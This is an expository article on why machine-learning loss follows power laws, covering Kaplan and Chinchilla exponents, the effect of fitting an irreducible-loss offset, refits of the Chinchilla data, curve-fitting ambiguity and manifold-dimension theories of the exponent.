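# Why machine-learning performance follows power laws, and whether recursion explains it

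## What a scaling law says and what needs explaining

A neural scaling law is an empirical relation between a machine-learning system's error and the size of the model, the amount of training data, or the amount of computation used in training. In many experiments the error falls as a power of one of these quantities, so each doubling of that quantity removes roughly the same fraction of the error. The pattern became prominent with language models. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reported it across six orders of magnitude in model size and eight in computation. Developers now use such curves to plan large training runs from the results of small ones. Why the curves have this shape remains an open question.

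### Loss, parameters, tokens, compute

The error here is the loss, the quantity that training reduces. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss at that position is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that followed. The model's loss is the average of these values over a large body of text from outside the training data, measured in nats. A loss of 3 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 20 for the right token, since e³ is about 20, and a loss of 6 nats corresponds to about 1 in 400. Researchers often quote the 20 or the 400 instead, which is called the perplexity.

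N is the number of parameters, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. D is the number of training tokens, or of examples where the data are not text. C is the training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single addition or multiplication. For a language model that goes through its data once, C is about 6ND. Kaplan and colleagues got the 6 by counting about one multiplication and one addition per parameter per token to make a prediction, and about twice as many operations to work out how to correct the parameters. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. Because the three quantities are linked, a curve of performance against one of them is hard to interpret without knowing whether the experimenters held the others fixed, made them effectively unlimited, or chose the best mix for each budget.

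### The general form

With x standing for N, D or C, the usual form of a scaling law is

L = E + A x^(-a)

Here a is the exponent, which sets how fast returns diminish, and A is the coefficient, which shifts the curve without changing the exponent. E is the irreducible loss (also called the offset), which remains however large x becomes.

The loss has a floor because text is only partly predictable. One continuation dominates after "the capital of France is", but dozens are reasonable after "she opened the", and even a perfect model could do no better than give each its true probability. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) makes this exact by writing the expected loss as the entropy of the next token given its context plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones and is zero only when they match.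 In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) interpret their fitted curves for images and video the same way, with E as an estimate of the entropy and the power-law term as an estimate of the divergence.

That reading assumes, as they state, that an unlimited model with unlimited data would reproduce the data distribution exactly. If the architecture cannot do so, the fitted E also includes the error it can never remove. For language, they could not get a meaningful estimate of the entropy even from the largest models of the time. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, point out a more basic difficulty, that no true generative model of natural language exists from which to define its entropy. In practice, the value of E comes from a curve fit.

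The offset E changes the shape of a scaling law on a log-log plot. When E is zero, log L = log A − a log x, which is a straight line with slope −a. When E is above zero, log L is no longer linear in log x, and the curve flattens as L approaches E. Only L − E falls on a straight line, and plotting it requires already knowing E. The slope of log L against log x at any point is −a(L − E)/L, so its magnitude is the true exponent a times the share of the loss that is still reducible. Where half the loss is irreducible, the slope measured from the plot gives half the true exponent.

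Barkeshli and colleagues showed the effect by fitting the losses of six models from Pythia, a public family of language models, with and without E. Leaving E out cut the exponent nearly in half and made the squared error of the fit almost ten times larger. They warn that in practice the underestimate can exceed a factor of two. The exponent can also differ between experimental regimes, so the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the law a local empirical model.

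Kaplan and colleagues fitted a compute exponent of 0.050, with no offset. At that exponent, halving the loss requires multiplying compute by a factor k where k^(-0.05) = 1/2, so k = 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰, or about a million. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) gets the same figure from the original plot, where the loss falls from 6 to 3 as compute grows from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻¹ petaflop-days.

Including an offset changes this calculation in two ways. A million times the compute would halve only the reducible part of the loss, so a model at 3 nats with a floor of 1.8 would get to 2.4, and no amount of compute would bring it to 1.5. Exponents fitted with an offset also tend to be larger. Barkeshli and colleagues obtained 0.16 for compute from the losses behind *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the study known as Chinchilla. At 0.16, halving the reducible part takes about 76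 times the compute. An exponent fitted with an offset is a different quantity from one fitted without it.

The distinction between exponent and coefficient also matters in practice. Forethought cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance about threefold each year, and notes that this lowers only the coefficient. At an exponent of 0.05 with no offset, a threefold saving lowers the loss by about 5 percent, and the next halving of the loss still takes a million times as much compute. Raising the exponent to 0.10 would reduce that factor to about a thousand for every later halving. The coefficient is also partly arbitrary, because it depends on how text is split into tokens.

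### Loss and capability

A model's accuracy on a task, such as the share of exam questions it answers correctly, need not follow the same curve as its loss. Accuracy cannot rise as a power law indefinitely, because it cannot exceed 100 percent.

In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) tested a series of models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The models were trained with between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ FLOPs. Accuracy stayed at the noise floor until about 10²² FLOPs, and the largest model solved 25.9 percent of the problems. When the researchers put the worked solution in the prompt with half its words masked, every model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs scored above 7 percent. The smaller models were improving in some relevant way that their unaided scores did not show. The researchers fitted S-shaped curves to accuracy.

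How common this irregularity is depends on what is held fixed. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18. On the rest, performance fell with scale, rose and fell, jumped late, or showed too much noise or too little trend to extrapolate. Changing the text used to measure the loss could also reverse which of two training datasets looked better. By contrast, *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues in which loss tracks capability across scales and architectures as long as the pretraining data stay the same. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) also cites controlled experiments in which accuracy often follows a simple power law in compute.

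These findings conflict less than they seem to. Two models trained on the same data may have the same accuracy whenever they have the same loss, even if accuracy barely changes over a wide range of losses and then changes steeply. Performance on a task can also keep improving when loss barely does. When Henighan and colleagues fine-tuned image-generating models to classify pictures, classification kept improving as a power of model size after the generative loss had nearly reached its floor. A theory of why loss follows a power law therefore would not, by itself, explain what models can do.

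### What an explanation must do

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues wrote that they had no solid theoretical understanding of their laws, and called the relations with model size and compute "especially mysterious". *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) still describes the laws' origins as debated. Part of the difficulty is that many processes generate power laws, and a theorist who sets out to derive one usually can, so the shape alone is weak evidence for any particular explanation. A good explanation has to meet three demands.

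An explanation of a scaling law needs a mechanism, meaning a chain of steps from the supposed cause to the loss curve. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) summarizes a wide range of theories, and the most common mechanism in its summary starts from the data. Patterns in the data occur with power-law frequencies, and the model learns the frequent ones first. The rare patterns it has not yet learned form a tail, and the total weight of that tail also shrinks as a power law.

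An explanation should also predict the exponent from something measured independently of the loss curve. Otherwise a theory can seem to agree with the measurements when only the form of the law matches, as in *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026). Its theorem bounds the remaining error by terms that fall with exponent 1/2 in both model size and data size. The paper calls this consistent with the observations of Kaplan and colleagues, but they measured exponents of 0.076 for parameters and 0.095 for data, though without an offset. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) predicts 0.2 for data and 0.25 for parameters by putting a published estimate of one text statistic into an existing derivation. It also acknowledges that such derivations probably cannot account for the diversity of measured exponents, and that nobody seems to have derived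 the law for compute. The most ambitious attempt is *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026), which predicts the exponent for data from two measured properties of text, with no free parameters.

Finally, an explanation must predict how the exponent changes when someone changes the supposed cause. Natural language contains many power laws, such as the one for word frequencies, and it is easy to match one of them to a loss curve after the fact. Intervening on the supposed cause helps show whether the match is a coincidence, and the theories disagree about what would happen. If the exponent comes from the statistics of the data, changing those statistics should change it. *Neural Scaling Universality* hypothesizes instead that changes to data or architecture alter the coefficients but not the exponents. When Barkeshli and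 colleagues trained small models on progressively simpler imitations of English, the exponent for parameters rose step by step while the exponent for data stayed near 0.5. This result is hard to reconcile with any theory that treats parameters and data alike.

### Four senses of recursion

Recursion means repeatedly applying the same process f to its own output, so that x_(n+1) = f(x_n). People invoke it in four places when they discuss scaling.

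- Language builds phrases inside phrases by reusing the same rules, and the exponents of language models might reflect this nested structure of the data.
- A looped model passes its internal state through the same block of layers several times, which in an early comparison by Kaplan and colleagues gave slightly lower loss for a given number of parameters, at the price of more compute per parameter.
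- A model that reasons step by step writes out intermediate results and produces each new step from the ones before it.
- AI systems may help to build better AI systems, which in turn help to build the next, a process that Forethought expects would run for a while and then top out.

The quantity on the horizontal axis depends on the kind of recursion. For nested language it is still N, D or C, but for the other kinds it may be the number of passes through a block, the length of the reasoning, or the amount of research effort. There is no reason to expect exponents measured against different quantities to be equal. The word "recursion" can also be used so broadly that it explains nothing. For example, training itself is recursive, since each update starts from the parameters produced by the previous one.

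In independent repetition, no attempt builds on another. Suppose a model answers the same question a hundred times from scratch and a checker picks out a correct answer. One could run the attempts all at once, or in any order, with the same result. This is parallel compute. Sequential compute goes into steps that build on earlier ones, so their order matters. Both can produce a smooth curve of success against compute, so one can't tell from the curve which kind produced it.

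Recursion does not lead to a power law by default either. If every pass removes 10 percent of the remaining error, the error after n passes is 0.9ⁿ times the original. This decline is exponential and eventually much faster than any power law. For the error to fall as n^(-a), the nth pass must remove only about a/n of the remaining error. With a = 0.5, that is about 5 percent at the tenth pass and 0.5 percent at the hundredth. To explain a power law in the number of passes by recursion, one therefore has to show why the fraction removed shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

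## Why the published exponents for language models changed

In 2020 the best-known estimate of the exponent for training data was 0.095. A 2022 study estimated it at 0.28, and a 2024 refit of that study's results raised it to 0.37. The exponent for parameters rose over the same period from 0.076 to about 0.35. Most of the rise comes from adding an offset to the formula, not from a change in how language models learn. The step from 0.28 to 0.37 corrected an error caused by an optimization program that stopped too early. A related dispute, about how fast models should grow as compute budgets grow, came largely from counting different parameters.

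### Kaplan's measurements

Hestness and colleagues reported power-law scaling in 2017. Barkeshli and colleagues credit that study, among others, with establishing the pattern across vision and language tasks. Kaplan and colleagues then measured it for Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. They trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on WebText2, a collection of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The datasets ranged from 22 million tokens to the full collection of about 23 billion.

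"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" measured each exponent in a separate experiment. The exponent for parameters (N) was 0.076, measured by training models of many sizes almost to convergence on the full dataset. The exponent for data (D) was 0.095, measured by training one large model on subsets of the text and stopping each run when the loss on unseen text stopped falling. The exponent for compute (C) was 0.050, measured from the lowest loss that any model size reached with a given amount of compute, after correcting for inefficient batch sizes. At these values, doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5 percent, and doubling the data lowers it by about 6 percent.

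None of the three fits has an offset. Kaplan and colleagues knew that the loss must level off eventually, but they saw no sign of a floor and assumed it was far below the losses they had reached.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also estimated how to divide a growing compute budget, C, between model size and data. The best model size grew as C^0.73, which left C^0.27 for data. With 100 times more compute, a developer would therefore train a model about 29 times larger on only 3.5 times as much text. Developers followed this approach, and four of the largest models of the next two years had between 175 and 530 billion parameters but were each trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

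### The Chinchilla formula and the best use of a budget

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* overturned that advice. Its authors trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split between N and D in three ways, one of which was to fit a single formula to all the final losses:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by training on finite data. The published values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, a = 0.34, B = 410.7 and b = 0.28.

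The formula turns the choice of model size into a short calculation. Training costs C = 6ND, so with a fixed budget D = C/(6N), and the reducible part of the loss becomes

A N^(-a) + B (6N/C)^b

The first term falls as N grows. The second rises, because a larger model leaves compute for fewer tokens. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero and multiplying by N gives

a A N^(-a) = b B D^(-b)

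In words, the budget is well spent when one percent more parameters would lower the loss by as much as one percent more data. Solving for N and D gives

N_opt = G (C/6)^(b/(a+b))

D_opt = (1/G) (C/6)^(a/(a+b))

where G = (aA/(bB))^(1/(a+b)). The exponent for N_opt has b on top, so the resource with the smaller exponent has to grow faster. Its term shrinks more slowly and would otherwise come to dominate the loss. With the published a and b, the best model size grows roughly as C^0.45 and the best dataset as C^0.55. Putting both back into the formula shows that the reducible loss falls with compute at an exponent of ab/(a+b), or about 0.15. The compute exponent is thus always smaller than either of the other two, because each increase in the budget has to pay for both.

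The other two methods did not rely on this formula. In the first, the researchers found the run with the lowest loss at each level of compute, and the best model size grew as C^0.50. In the second, they fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of different sizes at each one, and fitted a parabola to find the size with the lowest loss. The best size then grew as C^0.49. All three results are far from Kaplan's 0.73.

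They then tested the advice directly by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. With the published values, the formula gives a loss of 1.94 for Chinchilla and 1.99 for Gopher. As predicted, Chinchilla had the lower loss on every part of the Pile, a standard collection of text. It also scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a large set of exam-style questions, compared with Gopher's 60.0 percent. The comparison is good evidence that Gopher was too big for its compute budget, but two large runs are too few to determine whether the right exponent is 0.46 or 0.50.

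### Why the two studies disagreed about model size

One cause is that studies counted parameters differently. A Transformer has a table with a vector for every token in its vocabulary, and the numbers in this table are its embedding parameters. Kaplan and colleagues left them out of the parameter count N because models of different depths then fell on a single curve.

In a small model, this table can contain most of the parameters. With Kaplan's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a model with two layers and vectors 128 numbers long has about 0.4 million parameters outside the table and 6.4 million inside it. A model with 48 layers and vectors 1,600 numbers long has 1.47 billion outside and 0.08 billion inside. The larger model's N is 3,750 times the smaller one's on Kaplan's count, which excludes the table, but only about 230 times if the table is included. Leaving out the table makes the best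 model size appear to grow faster with compute, and this distortion fades only when models are large.

Porian and colleagues (2024) and Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced much of the disagreement to this count. Barkeshli and colleagues reproduced the effect with Transformers that had only two layers and a context of 100 tokens. When they counted every parameter, the best model size and the best dataset size grew at nearly equal rates. When they left out the embedding parameters, the exponent for model size was 0.74, almost exactly Kaplan's, and the exponent for dataset size was 0.39, a poorer match to Kaplan's 0.27.

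The Chinchilla study attributed the change to the learning-rate schedule. The learning rate sets how large a correction each training step makes, and developers usually lower it during a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for all their models, with a length of about 130 billion tokens. The loss measured partway through such a run is higher than the loss of a shorter run whose learning rate had finished falling, so short runs looked worse than they should have. This effect is largest at small compute budgets, where it makes smaller models trained for longer look best. It fades at large budgets, so the best model size appears to rise steeply as the budget grows.

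How much the schedule contributed is less clear. Porian and colleagues also found that it played a part, along with other factors, as did Pearce and Song. Barkeshli and colleagues got both the Kaplan and Chinchilla results without changing the schedule, and they suggest that it may matter more in deeper models.

The remaining cause is scale. "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models", the Chinchilla paper, reports that the best model size grows more slowly at high compute than at low compute, so a power law fitted to small models has too large an exponent. Many of Kaplan's models had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of the Chinchilla paper's had more than 500 million. The paper says this slowdown might mean that its own estimates of the best size are still too high. The effects of scale and bookkeeping overlap, because the embedding table makes up the largest share of the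 parameters in small models.

### What a missing offset does to an exponent

These causes explain why the exponent in the rule for model size fell from 0.73 to 0.50, but not why the exponent of the loss rose from 0.076 to 0.34, which is mostly due to the offset.

Suppose, for example, that the true law is L = 2 + x^(-0.5). At x = 1, 4, 16 and 64, the loss is 3, 2.5, 2.25 and 2.125. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of x and L has a slope of −0.082, so a researcher who used it would report an exponent of about 0.08 instead of 0.5. The fit would still look good, with an R-squared (the share of variation the line accounts for) of 0.94.

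The line runs below the first and last points and above the two in the middle, as happens when someone fits a straight line to a curve that flattens. Extrapolated to x = 256, the line predicts a loss of 1.84, which is below the floor of 2, while the true value is 2.06.

Subtracting the correct offset, E = 2, recovers the exponent of 0.5 exactly. Subtracting 1.9 instead, an error of 5 percent, lowers the fitted exponent by about a quarter, to 0.38. The line still looks nearly perfect, with an R-squared of 0.995.

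Omitting E also lowers the exponent for real models. In the Pythia refit, the exponent fell by nearly half. Barkeshli and colleagues expect that the exponent of 0.07 that Henighan and colleagues published in 2020 is too low for the same reason.

The Chinchilla formula also shows roughly what exponent a researcher would find without the offset. With unlimited data, its log-log slope against model size is 0.11 at 100 million parameters and 0.06 at 1 billion, and Kaplan's 0.076 lies between them. With an unlimited model, its slope against data is 0.09 at 5 billion tokens, close to Kaplan's 0.095. The two studies therefore describe similar curves where their ranges overlap, even though one reports an exponent more than four times the other's. They differ for very small models. The Chinchilla formula has a slope of 0.23 at a million parameters, while Kaplan and colleagues reported one steady trend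 down to that size and below. The two studies used different text and counted parameters differently, and the Chinchilla formula was never meant for models that small, so the offset may not be the whole explanation.

### The fault in Chinchilla's fit

The parametric fit was also problematic because it implied that a model of Chinchilla's scale should train on about 70 tokens per parameter. The other two methods gave about 20, which is also the ratio used to train Chinchilla.

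Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, investigated by recovering the data from a published figure. They opened the figure as a vector file, read the position of each dot to get its model size and compute, and matched its color to the scale to get its loss. After they set aside five outliers with very little data per parameter, 240 runs remained. Fitting the same formula to them gave

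L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The parameter exponent barely changed. The data exponent rose from 0.28 to 0.37, with a standard error of 0.02, and the offset rose by 0.12.

They found two faults behind the difference. The first was that the Chinchilla paper rounded the data exponent to 0.28, while comments in its source file gave 0.2849. The rounding inflates the data term by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens and accounts for most of the poor fit to the recovered losses.

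The second fault was that the fitting program stopped before it reached the best fit. The program adjusts the five constants until the error stops improving by a meaningful amount. The Chinchilla team had averaged the error over all the runs instead of adding it up, which made every improvement hundreds of times smaller. One of the paper's lead authors later confirmed this, which matters because the digitized losses are precise only to about 0.01 and cover only part of the original runs.

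The same early stop explains why the original paper reported such a narrow interval, 0.454 to 0.455, for the exponent describing how model size grows with compute. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs. The interval came from refitting the formula to resampled data, and each refit had stopped close to where it started, so the estimates barely varied.

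With the corrected values, the best model size grows as C^0.51 and the best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, so all three methods agree. When compute increases a thousandfold, the best ratio rises by about 80 percent under the original fit but falls by about 16 percent under the refit. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) altered the original analysis in various ways and also found that its practical advice held up.

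Such different exponents can both seem to describe the same runs because E, B and b can compensate for one another. A higher E with a larger b gives nearly the same curve as a lower E with a smaller b, until the loss gets close to E. At 10 billion tokens, E + B/D^b is about 2.275 nats with either the unrounded original values or the refitted ones. At 10 trillion tokens, well beyond the data, the two differ by 0.08 nats. This also limits how well the exponent can test a theory, since *Neural Scaling Universality* counts both 0.28 and 0.37 as close to its predicted one-third.

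### Whether one exponent fits every model size

The refit corrected the constants in the Chinchilla formula but kept the formula. Barkeshli and colleagues questioned the formula, which they say has no strong theoretical basis. They repeatedly fitted 80 percent of the same 240 losses and tested the predictions on the rest. A small neural network and a kernel regression, neither of which assumes a particular formula, had almost half the squared error of the Chinchilla formula in these tests.

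They also fitted a separate curve L = E + B/D^b for each model size, which reduced the squared error from 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 0.8 × 10⁻⁴. As they acknowledge, much of that improvement is expected because separate curves have many more constants to adjust. But the data exponent also varied with model size, mostly between 0.3 and 0.6, with a mean of 0.41. This suggests that 0.37 is a kind of average, so a theory that predicts a single data exponent has no single measured value to match.

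| Fit | Offset | Exponent for N | Exponent for D | Exponent for C | Growth of best N with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | none | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.050 | 0.73 |
| *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, parametric fit | 1.69 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| Barkeshli and colleagues, Chinchilla data | one per curve | too few points | 0.41 (mean) | 0.16 | 0.48 |

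The compute exponents for the Chinchilla fit and its refit come from ab/(a+b), and those in the bottom row come from the neural-network regression. The last column has hardly changed since 2022. When the method changes, the rule for splitting a budget changes much less than the data exponent does.

The Chinchilla formula adds a term for N to a term for D, which implies that extra data helps a small model exactly as much as it helps a large one. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) checked this on Farseer, a public grid of 404 training runs, and found that larger models gain more from extra data. The formula was accurate in the middle of the grid but missed by up to several percent at the corners, where a small model had trained on a lot of text or a large model on very little.

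Their remedy is one more constant:

L = E + (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k

When k = 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. Any other value makes the effect of data depend on model size, as the joint formula for N and D in Kaplan's paper already did. On a second grid of 134 runs, trained for the study, the average error for runs beyond the fitted range in both size and data fell from 5.2 to 0.7 percent. On the Farseer grid, it fell only from 2.5 to 2.3 percent. Those tests used three and seven runs, so the improvement is better established near the fitted range, where errors fell by half or more on both grids.

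The new constant k also changes what the exponent b means. With a model of unlimited size, the reducible loss in this formula falls as D^(-kb), so b alone no longer sets the rate of improvement. This b is therefore a different quantity from Chinchilla's b, and the two shouldn't be compared directly.

### How tightly the data determine a fit

Fitting methods still cause errors even when researchers agree on the formula. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined the method that fits a parabola at each compute budget, which Meta, DeepSeek and many others have used. When they applied it to noiseless losses generated from the Chinchilla formula, it recovered the exponent but got the coefficient wrong.

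The error arises because the true curve at a fixed budget is not a parabola. When a and b differ, the curve is steeper on one side, so the lowest point of the fitted parabola is slightly off the true optimum. It is off by the same factor at every budget, which changes the line's intercept but not its slope. The error in the intercept was 4.1 percent when models ranged from one-sixteenth to 16 times the best size, and 0.3 percent when they ranged from half to twice the best size.

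Real experiments can do worse, because their model sizes are not always centered on the optimum. For the runs behind Llama 3, Meta's 2024 family of models, Czech and colleagues found that the parabola method overestimated the best number of tokens by about 60 percent compared with a direct fit of the formula. At the budget of the largest Llama 3 model, that would waste 6.5 percent of the compute, or about $1.4 million. The two methods nearly agreed once they removed budgets with badly centered or weakly curved data. A 60 percent error wastes so little compute because the loss is nearly flat around the optimum, which also makes it hard to locate the optimum precisely from the losses.

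Czech and colleagues recommend fitting the whole formula directly and argue that its reputation for instability is undeserved. For any pair of exponents, a simple linear calculation finds the best E, A and B. The search then covers two numbers instead of five, and a computer can check a dense grid of exponent pairs.

When very different constants fit the data almost equally well, a better search can't settle which are right, and researchers have many opportunities to choose among them without noticing. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling in *(Mis)Fitting Scaling Laws*. Of these, 45 used a power law to describe their trends, but most left out details needed to reproduce the fit. The papers differed in their formulas, training setups and fitting methods. When Li and colleagues varied such choices, using both existing models and models they trained themselves,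 the conclusions could change substantially. They proposed a reporting checklist but did not prescribe one correct procedure, because they knew of none that guarantees a good fit.

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how much the fitted curves can vary under these choices. They applied the standard procedure to four sets of training runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data, and then searched for other constants that fit the runs at least as well. They extended the curves to 300 times the largest compute in each set. The most optimistic and most pessimistic curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset, in the compute needed to reach the same loss.

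Some of that spread reflects poor optimization. Mlodozeniec and Frei wrote a search program that can prove how close a fit is to the best possible one, and it showed that the standard procedure's error was 2 to 180 percent above the minimum. Even near-optimal fits can differ widely, though. On a synthetic dataset, two fits within 1 percent of the minimum gave estimates of the required compute that differed by a factor of 75. Mlodozeniec and Frei recommend that forecasts cover the full range of near-optimal fits, since a single set of constants can look far more certain than the data allow.

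## Exponents from the geometry and spectrum of data

Theories of scaling are hard to test on language, because the exponents depend on how the curve is fitted and nobody knows the exact structure of the data. They are easier to test on image classification and artificial regression tasks, where an experimenter can often control how complicated the data are and check whether the exponent changes. Without invoking recursion, researchers have traced the exponent in these settings to the number of independent ways in which the data vary, and to how quickly the variance falls from one direction in the data to the next.

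### Cutting a manifold into pieces

A color picture of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, but most combinations look like static. Realistic pictures vary in far fewer ways, such as the position of an object, its angle and the lighting. They lie on something like a curved sheet inside the 3,072-dimensional space of all possible pictures. Mathematicians call such a sheet a manifold, and the number of independent directions along it is its intrinsic dimension, d. The surface of a ball has d = 2, although the ball sits in three-dimensional space.

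Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, proposed that a neural network maps its inputs onto a manifold and uses extra parameters to divide it into smaller pieces. Their derivation starts with a d-dimensional cube whose sides have length 1, and a smooth function on it that the model has to approximate. Cutting the cube into N smaller cubes of side s gives N = s^(-d), so

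s = N^(-1/d)

The simplest approximation is a constant value in each small cube. If the function has a limited slope, it differs from that constant by at most an amount proportional to s. The squared error is then proportional to s², which is N^(-2/d).

A sloping piece does better. Near the center of a small cube, a smooth function equals its central value, plus its slope times the distance, plus a curvature term proportional to the distance squared. A linear piece matches everything except the curvature, so the error is proportional to s² and the squared error to s⁴. This gives

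L ∝ N^(-4/d)

The linear case is relevant because many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. A network of these units computes a function made of linear pieces. It can have many more pieces than parameters, but it can't adjust them all independently, so Sharma and Kaplan take the effective number of pieces to be N. The exponent is also 4/d for the loss used in language modeling, because the Kullback–Leibler divergence grows as the square of small errors in the model's predictions.

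The same reasoning works for data. If D examples are spread over a d-dimensional manifold, each has about 1/D of the volume to itself, in a region about D^(-1/d) wide, so the distance from a new input to the nearest training example shrinks as D^(-1/d). Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, proved that the loss falls at least as fast as this distance if the model is smooth and matches every training example. They expect it to fall faster in practice, with an exponent of about 4/d when the model is a good piecewise linear approximation.

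The formula explains why exponents can be so small. Halving the spacing cuts the loss by a factor of 16 in any dimension, but doing so requires 4 times as many points when d = 2 and about a million times as many when d = 20. The formula also suggests why the power laws hold over such a wide range of sizes. At d = 20, a millionfold increase in size only doubles the model's resolution, so there is little reason for its behavior to change abruptly.

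However, 4/d is a lower limit on the exponent, because a function with a simple structure can be easier to learn than others of the same dimension. For example, if the function is the sum of two functions of separate variables, a network can learn each part on its own, and the part with the higher dimension sets the exponent.

### Measuring the dimension

Sharma and Kaplan measured the dimension d separately from the exponent, using the distances between activation vectors in a trained network's last hidden layer. For each vector, they compared the distance to its nearest neighbor with the distance to its second-nearest. The chance that the second is at least twice as far away is 2^(-d), which is 1 in 4 for d = 2 and about 1 in a million for d = 20, so they could estimate d from the observed ratios. The method is fairly accurate up to about 20 dimensions and usually underestimates d beyond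 that.

Sharma and Kaplan tested the theory on artificial tasks in which a "student" network learns to imitate a randomly initialized "teacher" network. They varied the dimension of the task by giving the teacher between 2 and 19 inputs. The published version, *Scaling Laws from the Data Manifold Dimension* (2022), reports a best fit of d = 4.08/a, where d is the dimension measured inside the student and a is the exponent for parameters. The fitted constant is close to the predicted value of 4. The number of teacher inputs also rose in proportion to 1/a, but with a constant of about 5.6, so the close agreement depends on measuring the dimension inside the student instead of counting the teacher's inputs. This may be because a random teacher does not use all its inputs in a sufficiently complicated way.

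In a harder test, Sharma and Kaplan combined a teacher with three inputs and another with six. The measured dimension of the combined task was 7.9, but 4/a was 5.8, much closer to the 5.3 dimensions of the six-input task alone. The theory had predicted this departure from the simple formula. They also replaced the squared error with other powers of the error, and the exponent changed in proportion to the power, as predicted. These interventions are better evidence for the theory than the original match.

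The results for real images are less consistent. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, 4/a was 17.8 and the measured dimension was 17.0. But the networks were overfitting, meaning they did better on training images than on new ones, and using the training loss instead gave 4/a = 14.2. The power laws were less clear on three other image datasets. Bahri and colleagues, who studied the exponent for data, also found that it agreed closely with 4/d in teacher–student tasks but was less clearly related to 4/d on standard image datasets.

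### The miss on language models

For language, Sharma and Kaplan used the exponent of 0.076 published by Kaplan and colleagues, which implies a dimension d of about 53. They then measured the dimension in the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and found it was more than 90. A dimension of 90 would predict an exponent of 0.044. The theory allows the higher measured exponent because 4/d is only a lower limit. Sharma and Kaplan called the result consistent with their expectations but acknowledged that a match would have been more exciting.

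They measured a dimension between 50 and 80 in the first attention layer, a range that includes 53, but chose not to use this measurement because the model's prediction also depends on information that reaches it through later layers. They also found that vectors taken from a single passage of text had a dimension of only about 7, which suggests that no single number describes the geometry of text.

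The gap between the theory and the measurements looks larger now than in 2020. The theory describes how the reducible part of the loss falls, so it should be compared with an exponent fitted with an offset. The refit of the Chinchilla data gives an exponent of 0.35 for parameters, which implies a dimension of about 11, roughly one-eighth of the measured dimension. The inequality still holds, but it would hold for any exponent above 0.044, so it doesn't explain why the exponent is 0.35. Text may also lack the smoothness that the derivation needs, and other theories replace the manifold with many separate skills.

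### Four scaling regimes

The manifold argument applies only when the resource being increased is the one that limits performance. Bahri and colleagues distinguished four situations, depending on whether data or model size is growing and whether the other resource is scarce or plentiful.

| What grows | What stays fixed | Regime | Exponent | Source of the remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | A small model | Variance-limited | 1 | Random variation between datasets |
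| Width of the network | A small dataset | Variance-limited | 1 | Random variation between initial weights |
| Data | A model so large that it is no constraint | Resolution-limited | About 4/d or higher | Gaps between training examples |
| Model size | A dataset so large that it is no constraint | Resolution-limited | About 4/d or higher | Size of the pieces |

As a small model trains on more data, its loss approaches the loss it would reach with unlimited data, and the gap shrinks as 1/D, where D is the number of training examples. This happens because training minimizes an average over D randomly chosen examples, and the random error in such an average is typically proportional to D^(-1/2). These errors are as likely to push the trained weights one way as the other, so their first-order effects on the loss cancel when averaged over many datasets. The second-order effects don't cancel, and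 they are proportional to the errors' variance, which shrinks as 1/D.

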